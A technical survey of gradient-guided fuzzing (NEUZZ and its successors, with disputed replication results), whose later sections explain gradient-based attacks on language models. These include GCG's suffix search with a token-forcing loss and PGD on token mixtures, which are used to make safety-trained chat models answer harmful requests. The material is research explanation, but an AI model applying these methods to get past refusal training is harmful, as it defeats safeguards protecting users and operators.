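5. Run the real program on all the new inputs and keep those that reach new edges.
6. Retrain the network with these inputs and start again.

Ten rounds produce 5,120 inputs for each seed and edge. NEUZZ uses 100 randomly chosen edges and two seeds for each, so it runs the program about a million times between retrainings. When it retrains, it keeps only the older inputs that reached new edges. This prevents the network from forgetting what it learned, without letting the training set grow too quickly.

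The rule in step 2 comes from the fast gradient sign method, but the sign matters much less here than in an attack on an image. If a byte has the value 200, the search tries every value from 201 to 255 and from 199 down to 0, whether the gradient is positive or negative. For a single byte, the sign only determines which range comes first. In a group, it also determines which bytes rise together, so if two bytes have gradients with opposite signs, no trial raises both. NEUZZ therefore uses the gradient mainly to choose which bytes to mutate, and finds their new values by sweeping through the possible ones.

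NEUZZ found two bugs for which it had to locate the right field in the input but then only had to try extreme values. The program readelf reads the number of sections in a file from a field near the start. When NEUZZ set this number to 0, readelf followed a null pointer and crashed. In libjpeg, a sampling factor should be between 1 and 4, but NEUZZ set it to a large value, which made the program request too much memory.

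Another experiment shows how much a fixed ranking of the bytes can achieve. Dongdong She and colleagues removed the non-linear function from the hidden layer, which makes the network linear, so it ranks the bytes for a given edge in the same order for every seed. They then generated a million inputs with the linear network and a million with the original, and counted the new edges.

| Network | readelf | libjpeg | libxml | mupdf |
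|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,723 | 63 | 117 | 93 |
| Non-linear | 1,800 | 89 | 256 | 260 |
| Non-linear, after retraining | 2,020 | 159 | 297 | 329 |

On readelf, the linear network found almost as many edges as the non-linear one, so the important bytes may often be in the same places across seeds, such as in a file's header. On libxml and mupdf, the non-linear network, which can rank bytes differently for each seed, had a much larger advantage. Retraining helped on all four programs, but the retrained network also had the new inputs found in the previous million runs.

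The surrogate network is limited to edges that at least one training input took, although She and colleagues describe the randomly chosen edges as unexplored. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, explain that NEUZZ looks for new edges by finding the bytes that control a known edge and changing them so that the program may take the other side of the branch. For example, if a program takes one side when a certain byte is 0 and the other side for every other value, a large gradient at that byte can lead the fuzzer to the second side even if no earlier input reached it. Unlike branch distance, the gradient doesn't measure how close the input is to the new edge.

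### The original results

She and colleagues tested NEUZZ on ten programs that read six types of file, including PDF, JPEG and XML. All the fuzzers started with the inputs AFL had produced in one hour and ran for 24 hours. The study compares NEUZZ with ten other fuzzers, but only five of them ran on these programs. The table gives the total number of bugs found and the total number of edges covered beyond those the starting inputs had covered.

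| Fuzzer | Bugs | New edges |
|---|---|---|
| NEUZZ | 60 | 24,317 |
| AFL | 29 | 9,123 |
| AFLFast | 27 | 11,529 |
| AFL with laf-intel | 26 | 8,416 |
| KleeFL (coverage on seven programs) | 14 | 5,299 |
| VUzzer | 7 | 1,799 |

AFLFast is a version of AFL that spends more time on rarely taken paths, and KleeFL gives AFL extra seeds produced by KLEE. NEUZZ found 31 previously unknown bugs that the other fuzzers missed. Dongdong She and colleagues say NEUZZ covered three times as many edges as the other fuzzers, but its total across all ten programs was 2.7 times AFL's and 2.1 times AFLFast's.

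NEUZZ's lead over AFL varied widely between programs. NEUZZ found 4,942 new edges in readelf, compared with 746 for AFL. In zlib, a small compression library, NEUZZ found 376 and AFL found 374, perhaps because the fuzzers had reached most of the code they could.

The ratio also depends on leaving out the first hour. AFL's starting inputs covered about 46,000 edges across the ten programs. When those edges are included, NEUZZ covered about 28% more edges than AFL. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to measure progress during the test, but it makes the difference in final coverage look much larger.

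Another comparison gave NEUZZ and AFL the same number of trials, a million mutated inputs on each of four programs. NEUZZ found between 3 and 13 times as many new edges as AFL. On readelf, for instance, it found 1,800 and AFL found 213. This comes closer to testing whether a gradient reduces the number of trials needed, but the two fuzzers also mutate inputs differently. To isolate the gradient's contribution, a test would have to apply NEUZZ's sweeps to randomly chosen bytes.

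On LAVA-M, a set of four programs with planted bugs, NEUZZ combined the gradient with other methods. It split the four-byte comparisons that guard the bugs into single-byte checks, as laf-intel does. It then used the gradient to find a byte that might affect the first check, and tried every value for that byte and for each of the neighbouring bytes.

In five hours, NEUZZ found all the listed bugs in three of the programs and 1,582 bugs in the fourth, `who`, which has 2,136 listed. Its total across all four, including unlisted bugs, was 1,719, compared with the 1,675 that Angora's developers had reported. Redqueen succeeded on the same bugs without a gradient, which shows that a fuzzer can get past the comparisons guarding them without a surrogate.

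She and colleagues also tested 50 randomly chosen programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In six hours, NEUZZ found bugs in 31 of them, Driller in 25 and AFL in 21. NEUZZ found bugs in every program where Driller or AFL did. But it again had the help of split comparisons, which probably explains some of its lead over AFL.

All these figures come from NEUZZ's developers. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) disputes their main claims. *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) attributes that study's results to errors in its experiments.

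### MTFuzz

Two years after NEUZZ, much of the same team built a successor that trains its network on more information about each run. She, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *MTFuzz*, ask the network to predict three things:

- **Edge coverage:** whether the program takes each edge, as in NEUZZ.
- **Approach level:** how close the program comes to each edge. The value is 1 if the program takes the edge, 0.5 if it takes an edge leading directly to it, and 0 otherwise.
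- **Call context:** which series of function calls leads to each edge.

Call context can distinguish runs that have the same edge coverage. Suppose a program takes two numbers and calls a function on each, and the function copies data only if its number is positive. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 8) both make the function take each side of its branch once. But with (0, 8), the copy happens in the second call instead of the first, and in the *MTFuzz* example it overflows a buffer.

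All three predictions use the same 512 numbers, which the first part of the network calculates from the input. MTFuzz gives each byte a score by adding up the absolute rates at which these numbers change with the byte:

score of byte i = |∂z₁/∂xᵢ| + |∂z₂/∂xᵢ| + … + |∂z₅₁₂/∂xᵢ|.

MTFuzz then tries every value from 0 to 255 at each of the 1,024 highest-scoring positions. The score uses the gradient's absolute values, which discards the signs, so MTFuzz uses the gradient only to decide where to mutate. The score also isn't specific to any one edge, and a byte can rank highly because it affects many parts of the program's behaviour.

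MTFuzz also changes the loss so that the network can't do well by ignoring rare edges. When an input takes an edge, the loss for that edge is multiplied by the number of training inputs that didn't take it, divided by the number that did. If 20 out of 2,000 inputs take an edge, the factor is 1,980/20 = 99. For retraining, MTFuzz keeps the inputs that reached new edges, along with inputs that take the rarest known edges.

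When a program compares part of its input with a fixed value, MTFuzz copies that value into the input, as Redqueen does. The MTFuzz paper credits this copying, not the gradient, for the tool's results on LAVA-M, where it found 1,833 bugs in `who`.

On the same ten programs as before, MTFuzz found 71 bugs in 24 hours, compared with 60 for NEUZZ, 58 for Angora and 29 for AFL. It also covered an average of 1,277 more new edges per program than NEUZZ. The NEUZZ study had not run Angora on these programs. Angora, which estimates gradients from runs of the real program, found almost as many bugs as NEUZZ and covered more edges on four of the six programs for which the MTFuzz study reports Angora's coverage. A neural surrogate was therefore not clearly better than numerical search on the branch conditions themselves.

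### PreFuzz

In the same study that explains NEUZZ's choice of edges, Wu and colleagues developed PreFuzz, which changes how the fuzzer uses the network. NEUZZ and MTFuzz choose known edges at random, which wastes trials if earlier inputs have already explored the other side of the branch. The problem is worst in small programs, where the fuzzer soon reaches most of the edges. PreFuzz gives priority to edges that can still lead to unexplored code. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this reduced the average number of edges to consider in each cycle by 24%, from 1,230 to 935.

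Their second change adds randomness. NEUZZ always mutates bytes in the order the gradient gives, so a wrong ranking can make it use many runs on unimportant bytes. Wu and colleagues had observed that AFL's havoc stage found new edges much faster than NEUZZ did, so they added a stage that reuses AFL code and selects bytes at random, guided by the gradient. This stage can still change low-ranked bytes, so the search depends less on the surrogate's accuracy.

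## Whether neural program smoothing beats ordinary fuzzing

NEUZZ's developers reported that it covered about three times as many new edges as other fuzzers, but they chose the programs and ran the tests themselves. Two other teams later tested it on larger sets of programs. The first found that NEUZZ had a modest average lead over AFL, but the second found that AFL usually did better, a result that NEUZZ's developers dispute.

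### Nine familiar programs and nineteen others

Wu and colleagues tested AFL, NEUZZ and MTFuzz on 28 programs. Nine came from the original NEUZZ study, and the other 19 were common in fuzzing papers from 2020. The team kept the NEUZZ study's running times, again left out the edges AFL covered in its first hour, and averaged the results over five runs.

Wu and colleagues counted edges in two ways. The first, which NEUZZ's developers had used, counts the positions in AFL's coverage table that a fuzzer newly reaches. The second, which Wu and colleagues preferred, uses afl-showmap, a tool that comes with AFL, and gives much higher numbers. On libsass, a program that processes style sheets, AFL's total by the second method was 198,976, although AFL's standard table has only 65,536 positions. The second method must therefore count some edges more than once, presumably by counting an edge again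 when the program takes it a different number of times.

The table adds up the published results for each group of programs.

| Programs | AFL, afl-showmap count | NEUZZ, afl-showmap count | AFL, original count | NEUZZ, original count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the NEUZZ study | 140,587 | 234,725 | 9,368 | 26,277 |
| libsass | 198,976 | 162,717 | 10,385 | 8,492 |
| The other 18 | 227,875 | 229,607 | 26,158 | 27,374 |
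| All 28 | 567,438 | 627,049 | 45,911 | 62,143 |

Over all 28 programs, NEUZZ found 10.5% more edges than AFL by the afl-showmap count and 35.3% more by the original count. But almost all of this lead comes from the nine programs in the first row. On those nine, NEUZZ found 2.8 times as many new edges as AFL by the original count, so an independent team came close to reproducing the original result. On the other 19 programs together, NEUZZ found 2% fewer than AFL.

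NEUZZ covered more edges than AFL, as counted by afl-showmap, on all nine of the original programs but on only 10 of the other 19. Its edge count ranged from 31.2% below AFL's on jhead to 180.5% above it on readelf.

NEUZZ's developers had used four of the nine programs to choose its settings, which may have favoured it on those four. Five of the nine also come from one package, GNU Binutils, and read the same type of file, so they are a narrow sample of software. Wu and colleagues found that NEUZZ's lead tended to grow with program size, which fits their view that it wastes more trials on already explored branches in small programs.

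### How much of the lead comes from the gradient

To test whether the gradient identifies useful bytes, Wu and colleagues reversed NEUZZ's ranking to concentrate on the bytes with the smallest gradients. The normal version found 8.1% more edges than the reversed one, as counted by afl-showmap. The ranking therefore gave some information about which bytes were useful, although the reversed version did better on five of the 28 programs.

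The reversed version also beat AFL, by 2.3% on the afl-showmap count and by 24% on the original count. On readelf, where NEUZZ had its largest percentage lead, AFL found 14,329 edges, the reversed version 34,994 and the normal version 40,186. The reversed version kept about 80% of the normal version's lead over AFL on that program, so most of the lead probably came from parts of the method other than the ranking, such as trying a long series of values for whole groups of bytes.

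This test still doesn't compare the gradient with random choice. If the gradient's ranking of bytes is informative, reversing it should do worse than choosing bytes at random, so the 8.1% difference probably overstates what NEUZZ gains over random choice.

MTFuzz found 8.9% more edges than AFL, as counted by afl-showmap, but much of its lead came from a module that uses no gradient. This module changes each input byte in turn and checks whether that alters the values tested at an unexplored branch. When Wu and colleagues turned the module off and gave MTFuzz the same mutation method as NEUZZ, the lead over AFL fell to 1.9%.

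Wu and colleagues replaced NEUZZ's simple network with three more elaborate types, which process the input as a sequence or look for local patterns, but the results stayed within about 3% of the original's. They explain that NEUZZ relies on the network to connect known edges with input bytes, so predicting the coverage of unseen inputs more accurately may not help much.

Random mutation had a larger effect. AFL's havoc stage found an average of 2.256 new edges per second, compared with 0.259 for NEUZZ and 0.099 for AFL's fixed series of mutations. AFL as a whole found 0.235 per second. If these averages can be combined, AFL spent about 6% of its time in the havoc stage. A fuzzer that used this stage more would have been a stronger baseline for NEUZZ.

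PreFuzz, the team's own fuzzer, found 43.1% more edges than NEUZZ. Adding gradient-guided random mutation to NEUZZ raised its edge count by about 28%, and better edge selection raised that count by another 11.9%. PreFuzz's random stage also found edges 62% faster than AFL's havoc stage. This suggests that the gradient can help a random search, but the two stages started from different inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect.

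### The comparison with AFL++

In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023), Maria-Irina Nicolae, Max Eisele and Andreas Zeller compared fuzzers on 23 programs, running each fuzzer 30 times per program for 24 hours each time. The experiments used more than 11 years of processor time and 5.5 years of GPU time. AFL covered more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs, and AFL++ was the best fuzzer on 10 of the 23.

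The team built MLFuzz, a test platform that gives learning-based fuzzers access to a GPU. They left out MTFuzz because it has to compile each program five different ways, which they considered impractical. They also had to repair and update the older fuzzers' code before running it.

Nicolae and colleagues argue that earlier tests favoured neural fuzzers by running programs slowly. Those tests apparently restarted the program for every input and passed the input through a file. Persistent mode instead keeps the program running, while a small piece of code called a harness repeatedly takes a new input from shared memory and passes it to the function under test. This can increase runs per second by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the program.

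Faster program runs help an ordinary fuzzer more than a neural one, because a neural fuzzer also spends time on its network. Suppose NEUZZ trains for two minutes and then runs a million inputs. The cycle takes 1,120 seconds at 1,000 runs a second and 220 seconds at 10,000, so NEUZZ becomes about five times as fast while a fuzzer without a network becomes ten times as fast. Time spent calculating gradients would reduce NEUZZ's gain further.

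How the tested programs are compiled can also distort a comparison. An earlier study of Havoc-MAB, a fuzzer that learns which random mutations to use, found that AFL++ did worse than AFL. Nicolae and colleagues point out that the study ran AFL++ on programs compiled for AFL, which works but is inefficient.

To give neural smoothing a better chance, they also wrote their own version, Neuzz++, as an add-on to AFL++. Once the queue contains at least 200 inputs, Neuzz++ trains a network with the same structure as NEUZZ's. It retrains at most once an hour, and only if AFL++ has added at least ten new inputs. Unlike NEUZZ, it calculates gradients only when it needs them and keeps the network in memory. AFL++ still uses its own random mutations, and each method can build on inputs the other finds.

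Neuzz++ did better than the older neural fuzzers, but AFL++ covered more code on 19 of the 23 programs. Since Neuzz++ contains most of AFL++, the comparison is close to a test of AFL++ with and without a neural surrogate. On most programs, the surrogate evidently added less coverage than ordinary fuzzing would have in the same time.

### Accuracy when most answers are "no"

NEUZZ's developers reported that its network predicted about 95% of edges correctly. Nicolae and colleagues tested the network in Neuzz++ on harfbuzz, a library that arranges text in different scripts, and found an accuracy of 0.93 but an F1 score of only 0.07.

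The F1 score measures how well a model finds the cases where the right answer is "yes", which here means that the program took the edge. It combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This equals 2T / (2T + W), where T is the number of correct "yes" answers and W is the number of wrong answers of either kind. Correct "no" answers raise the accuracy but don't appear in this formula.

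The harfbuzz scores show how much accuracy and F1 can differ. If both scores describe the same 10,000 predictions, an accuracy of 0.93 means 700 are wrong. An F1 score of 0.07 means only about 26 are correct "yes" answers, because (2 × 26) / (2 × 26 + 700) is about 0.07. The other 9,274 are correct "no" answers.

A model that always predicted "no" would be useless for choosing bytes, but it would be at least about as accurate as the network. It would be wrong only when the program had taken the edge, which happened in at most 726 cases (the 26 that the network identified plus any it missed), so its accuracy would be at least 0.927.

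The imbalance arises because each input typically covers only a small fraction of the edges in the training data. The rare edges matter most for fuzzing because they lead to code that few inputs have reached.

A low F1 score doesn't prove that the gradient is useless, however. To calculate F1, a researcher first has to turn each predicted probability into "yes" or "no", usually by checking whether it is above one half. NEUZZ uses the gradient to rank bytes for one edge at a time. If z is the network's score for the edge before conversion to a probability p, then

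∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ.

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every byte, so a very low p shrinks all the rates without changing their order. The network could therefore predict "no" for every input and still rank the right byte first. The reversal test supports this, because the gradient's ranking helped on most programs. But a network that has learned little about which inputs take an edge is unlikely to rank the bytes well.

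### Aiming at edges that no input has taken

Nicolae and colleagues also argue that NEUZZ can't aim at new code and finds new edges only by accident. Its training data includes only the edges that earlier inputs have taken, so the network has no output for an edge that no input has reached.

She et al. confirm the limitation in their paper. They also describe the method as changing an edge's output from 0 to 1. That description fits a known edge that the current seed doesn't take, but reaching such an edge doesn't increase total coverage.

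Wu and colleagues partly answer the objection. They explain that changing the bytes that influence whether the program takes a known edge can send it down the other side of the branch, so the search is not purely accidental.

But this works only next to code that the fuzzer has already reached. Suppose a program tests byte 10 and, only if the test succeeds, tests byte 50. If every earlier input failed the first test, the training data may contain no sign that byte 50 matters. The gradient can help NEUZZ find an input that passes the first test, but NEUZZ has to retrain on that input before it can learn about the second.

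It also doesn't show which value to choose. Suppose a program takes one side of a branch only when a four-byte number equals 1,000,000, and no training input has reached that side. Nothing in the training data would then lead the network to predict that 999,999 is closer to 1,000,000 than 5 is.

Nicolae and colleagues suggest adding unreached edges to the training data, as PreFuzz does for neighbours of known edges. This would give the fuzzer a list of possible targets, but every training input would be labelled as not reaching them. The network could learn to predict "not reached" regardless of the bytes, so its gradient might still not indicate how to change the input.

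### The rebuttal from NEUZZ's developers

In a 2024 rebuttal, She and colleagues call the main conclusion of the 2023 study entirely wrong and identify four faults in its tests of NEUZZ.

The most important fault in the setup is a failure to start persistent mode correctly. Without that mode, NEUZZ would have completed fewer runs in 24 hours than a fuzzer that used it properly, even if NEUZZ chose its inputs just as well. A comparison over equal time would then partly measure the setup fault.

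When Nicolae and colleagues tested the fuzzers without persistent mode in the 2023 study, NEUZZ's coverage fell by 3% to 44%, depending on the program. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation above, because turning persistent mode off should have made no direct difference if NEUZZ had never used it. But the loss could be indirect, because NEUZZ starts with the inputs that AFL finds in an hour, and AFL finds fewer when it runs more slowly without persistent mode.

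The second fault that She and colleagues report is a program crash in the test setup. This crash interferes with the experiment, unlike a crash that a fuzzer finds, which counts as a success.

Third, they say that the 2023 team should not have collected its training data by fuzzing from several seeds, and should have cleaned the data more before training. This is harder to accept as a simple error, because She and colleagues said in the original paper that any existing inputs could potentially train the network if they made the program behave in diverse ways. Using several seeds is an ordinary way to get such inputs.

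The network's results on individual programs also suggest that multiple seeds were not the main difficulty. In the 2023 study, 12 programs started with a single seed or only a default one, and the F1 scores on these programs were still between 0.03 and 0.30. Those scores come from Neuzz++, though, so they don't show how well the original NEUZZ would have learned from the same data.

The fourth fault is that the 2023 team failed to collect some of the inputs NEUZZ generated. Any new edges those inputs reached would be missing from NEUZZ's measured coverage, making it too low even if the fuzzer had worked perfectly.

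Dongdong She and colleagues then corrected the setup and tested NEUZZ against AFL on four programs, with five runs each. NEUZZ covered about 10%, 2%, 34% and 27% more edges than AFL. For these four programs, the results contradict the finding that AFL was usually better. The variation between runs isn't reported, so it is unclear whether the 2% difference is more than chance.

The corrected gains are much smaller than the threefold gain originally claimed, but the two may not be comparable. The original figure counted only new edges, and it is unclear from the rebuttal whether the corrected ones do too. If they are for total coverage, they are roughly in line with the original results, in which NEUZZ's total coverage was only about 28% higher than AFL's. If they are for new edges only, NEUZZ's advantage on these programs was far below threefold.

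The rebuttal also doesn't compare NEUZZ with AFL++, so it can't show that NEUZZ beats the stronger of the two ordinary fuzzers. A 10% lead over AFL could disappear against AFL++ if AFL++ improves on AFL by as much.

### Results that don't depend on the disputed runs

The alleged faults make the 2023 comparison between AFL and NEUZZ unreliable. AFL's lead on 20 of 23 programs may result partly or wholly from the setup. AFL++'s first place on 10 programs is also less certain, since a corrected NEUZZ might have won on some of them.

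These objections apply less to the results for Neuzz++, which She and colleagues don't discuss. AFL++ runs the program for Neuzz++ and saves the inputs it finds, so a fault in how NEUZZ starts persistent mode or in how the team collected NEUZZ's output should not affect Neuzz++. The complaint about training data could apply, because Neuzz++ learns from whatever inputs AFL++ has collected, but a practical fuzzer has to cope with such data.

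Neuzz++'s losses to AFL++ are the best evidence in these studies on whether a neural surrogate improves a modern fuzzer, and they suggest that it usually doesn't. They don't prove that NEUZZ would lose too, because Neuzz++ isn't an exact copy of it. The limit on unseen edges follows from NEUZZ's own description, so it doesn't depend on the disputed runs.

However, all these comparisons gave the fuzzers equal time. A surrogate could reduce the number of runs needed to find an edge and still lose because it takes too long to train and use.

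## Gradient-guided search over tokens

NEUZZ has to train a surrogate because programs don't provide a gradient. A language model has a gradient, but its input is a sequence of tokens, and a token can't change by a small amount. An attack on an image can move a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, compute a new gradient and move again. No token lies between "cat" and "dog", so a search over text has to make each replacement in one jump. The gradient is accurate only for very small changes, so it can only estimate the effect of such a jump.

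### Estimating the effect of a replacement

The estimate comes from the one-hot codes. Suppose a position holds token a and the searcher wants to try token b. The change to the one-hot code is −1 in a's place, +1 in b's place and 0 everywhere else. Putting this change into the linear approximation gives

new loss ≈ old loss + g(b) − g(a),

where g(a) and g(b) are the entries for the two tokens in the token gradient, the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot code at that position. A single backward pass computes the token gradient at every position, and so an estimate for every possible replacement. At any one position g(a) is the same for all replacements, so the search can rank them by g(b) alone. The most negative entry promises the largest fall in the loss.

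The network multiplies the one-hot code by its embedding table, so the chain rule gives

g(b) = e₁h₁ + e₂h₂ + … + eₘhₘ,

where e₁ to eₘ are the numbers in b's embedding and h₁ to hₘ are the rates at which the loss changes with each number in the embedding at that position. The estimated change therefore depends on the difference between the embeddings of a and b, and it is most reliable when that difference is small. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that a language model handles abnormally, attributes the errors in these estimates to tokens that are far from the current one. It searches only among nearby tokens for this reason.

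A small example shows how the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a searcher wants a model to continue a sentence with the word "blue" and can change one token, currently "stone". For simplicity, let each embedding be a single number z, and let the loss be (z − 2)². "Stone" has z = 0, so the loss is 4 and falls at a rate of 4 per unit increase in z.

| Token | z | Estimated change in loss | Measured loss | Probability of "blue" |
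|---|---|---|---|---|
| stone (current) | 0 | – | 4 | 1.8% |
| lake | 1 | −4 | 1 | 37% |
| sky | 2.5 | −10 | 0.25 | 78% |
| neon | 5 | −20 | 9 | 0.01% |

The estimate ranks "neon" first and predicts a loss of −16, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability. The measured loss is 9, so "neon" raises the loss, and a search that measures all three replacements will reject it and keep "sky". This problem would hardly arise with a continuous input, because the search could raise z to 0.1, where the estimated loss of 3.60 is close to the true 3.61, and then compute a new gradient.

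*ADAPT* (2026) tested the ranking in feature visualisation, a search for text that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. The gradient's top-ranked replacements produced more than their share of the improvements, but improvements were spread almost evenly across the middle of the ranking, so the gradient had ranked many good replacements too low. It also favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued others that lowered the loss.

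### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to attack a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. Each one-hot code stands for a character, and the attack tries to raise the loss on the correct topic. Because the attack compares replacements across all positions, it ranks them by g(b) − g(a) and picks the one with the largest value.

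A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single replacements. Measuring the effect of each would take 13,800 forward passes, but HotFlip estimates all the effects from one forward and one backward pass. To change several characters, it keeps the ten altered texts whose changes have the highest total estimated effect, computes a new gradient for each, and makes one more change to each.

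By changing up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the news items. When Ebrahimi and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 50%, the attack changed only 4.18% of the characters on average. People's median accuracy at identifying the topic was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the attack had rarely changed what an item was about.

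Fooling a model by replacing whole words was much harder. The team attacked a classifier that decides whether a film review is positive, and allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they fooled it on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Much of the difficulty came from the strict rules, which left few words to choose from.

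HotFlip acts on the estimate without first measuring the competing replacements. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, added that measurement. They wanted to find out what a language model had learned in training, so they searched for extra tokens that would help it do a harmless task, such as filling a blank with a word that fits the mood of a film review. The search takes one of the extra tokens at a time:

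1. Use the gradient to list the k tokens that promise the largest improvement at that position, where k is typically 10 or 100.
2. Run the model once with each of them.
3. Keep the one that gives the right answers the highest probability.

The resulting prompts were strings of mostly unrelated words, but they worked better than a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. Accuracy on film reviews rose from 63.2% to 82.3% for BERT and from 85.2% to 91.4% for RoBERTa. Gradient-guided search can therefore find useful behaviour in a network as well as failures.

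AutoPrompt computes its estimates from the gradient with respect to the embedding instead of the one-hot code. The chain rule above makes the two estimates identical, although *GlitchMiner* presents AutoPrompt's as more accurate. AutoPrompt's advantage over HotFlip is that it measures several candidates before choosing one.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended AutoPrompt into Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and used it to test chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The search adds a 20-token suffix to the request and adjusts only the suffix.

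GCG needs a loss that falls as the model comes closer to complying. There are many ways to word an answer, so the attack specifies only how the answer should begin, with a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. If the tokens of this phrase are t₁ to t_H, the loss is

L = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_H)],

where each probability assumes that the model has already produced the earlier tokens of the phrase. This is often called a token-forcing loss. One forward pass computes every term, because the model can read the suffix and the whole phrase together. Zou and colleagues repeat the request in the phrase because a single agreeable word would be too easy a target. A suffix that changed the subject to something harmless could also make the model answer agreeably.

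Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass to get the token gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Create 512 trial suffixes, each by choosing a position at random and replacing its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every trial suffix and measure its true loss.
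5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single replacements, counting the few that leave a token unchanged. One backward pass estimates the effect of all of them. The lists narrow the replacements to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the search measures 512 of those at each step, or 0.08% of the 640,000. A run of 500 steps measures 256,000 trial suffixes, while measuring every replacement would take 320 million forward passes.

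GCG uses the gradient only to discard the least promising 99% of tokens at each position. It then tests a random sample of the remaining replacements and selects the one with the lowest measured loss. The first token in a list is as likely to be tested as the 256th. Because each step draws 512 trials from 5,120 replacements, it tests the replacement with the best estimate only about one time in ten. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024) points out that with a perfectly accurate gradient, the search could take the first-ranked token at once, without any trials.

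The search also adopts the best of the 512 trials even if the current suffix had a lower loss, which may sometimes help it leave a local minimum.

The only important difference between GCG and AutoPrompt is in step 3. AutoPrompt uses all its forward passes on one position, while GCG spreads them over all 20 positions in the suffix, about 26 per position. If AutoPrompt's chosen position already holds a good token, the step is wasted, but GCG can still improve one of the other 19.

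GCG resembles NEUZZ in that both use a gradient to choose candidate changes, then run the real system to determine which to keep. *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* draws a similar parallel between the error in the token gradient and the error that arises when an attacker uses one network's gradient to attack another. GCG's gradient comes from the network under attack, but it describes how that network would respond to fractions of tokens, which the network never receives in use.

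GCG has better information than NEUZZ. Its gradient is exact for small changes, while NEUZZ's comes from a network that may have learned little about the program. Running the model itself also gives a loss, which shows whether a failed trial came closer to the target, whereas running the program in NEUZZ shows only which edges it took.

### Mixtures of tokens

Another approach makes small steps possible again by searching over mixtures of tokens. The network receives each mixture as a blend of the tokens' embeddings, so the search can follow the gradient as it would for an image and round to real tokens only at the end.

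This rounding can undo all the progress. In the example with "blue", a mixture of 0.6 "stone" and 0.4 "neon" has z = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2, which gives a loss of 0. Rounding to the token with the larger share gives "stone", which has a loss of 4, and "neon" would be worse, with a loss of 9. By contrast, rounding a pixel moves it by at most half a brightness level.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, a method designed to keep the mixtures close to real tokens. GBDA gives every token at every position an adjustable score. Before each run, it adds random noise to the scores, divides them by a "temperature" T, and applies a softmax to get the shares of the mixture. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1 and 0, their shares are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first token's share is more than 0.9999, so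 the mixture is almost a real token, but the scores still have a gradient.

When the search ends, GBDA uses the scores without noise as probabilities and draws real tokens from them. A draw may fail even if the search has minimised the smooth loss, so Guo and colleagues draw repeatedly until one works or they reach a limit. This defeated ordinary text classifiers, reducing BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, for example.

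GBDA did much worse on chat models. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness that may help explain this. The noise and the low temperature make each mixture look like a real token, but nothing pushes the underlying probabilities towards one choice. The search can finish with probability still spread over many tokens at each position, and some combinations of those tokens will fail as attacks.

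Their own method adapts PGD, the standard attack on images, and applies two projections after each gradient step. The first makes the shares at each position non-negative and has them add up to 1, which removes tokens with small shares. If a step leaves three tokens with 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1, the projection subtracts 0.2 from each and replaces the negative result with zero, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

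The second projection limits how evenly the tokens can share a position. It uses the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.42 for shares of 0.7 and 0.3. If the limit is 0.18, the projection changes these shares to 0.9 and 0.1, so rounding then changes the input less.

After every step, the method also rounds each position to the token with the largest share, runs the model on the resulting text and records the true loss. At the end it returns the best text it has tested, so a mixture can't count as a success if it stops working when rounded. Like GCG, the method evaluates candidates by running the model on real text, but here the result doesn't affect the next gradient step.

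Geisler and colleagues compared the three methods on Vicuna, an open chat model with seven billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

| Method | Success within 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on mixtures | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD took about 1,700 steps in a minute and GCG only about 18, because each GCG step tests hundreds of trial suffixes. Their success rates were nevertheless similar, so one well-tested token replacement achieved far more than one small step through mixtures of tokens. PGD's times are averages over 25 prompts attacked in parallel. In some of Geisler and colleagues' tests, PGD matched GCG's result in as little as a tenth of the time.

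The second projection contributed little to the gain over GBDA. The average loss was 0.085 without it and 0.078 with it, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the different way of representing mixtures. By the end of a run on another model, the search had narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. Finding a better real prompt could still take many steps, and they concluded that real prompts are much harder to find than mixtures that work.

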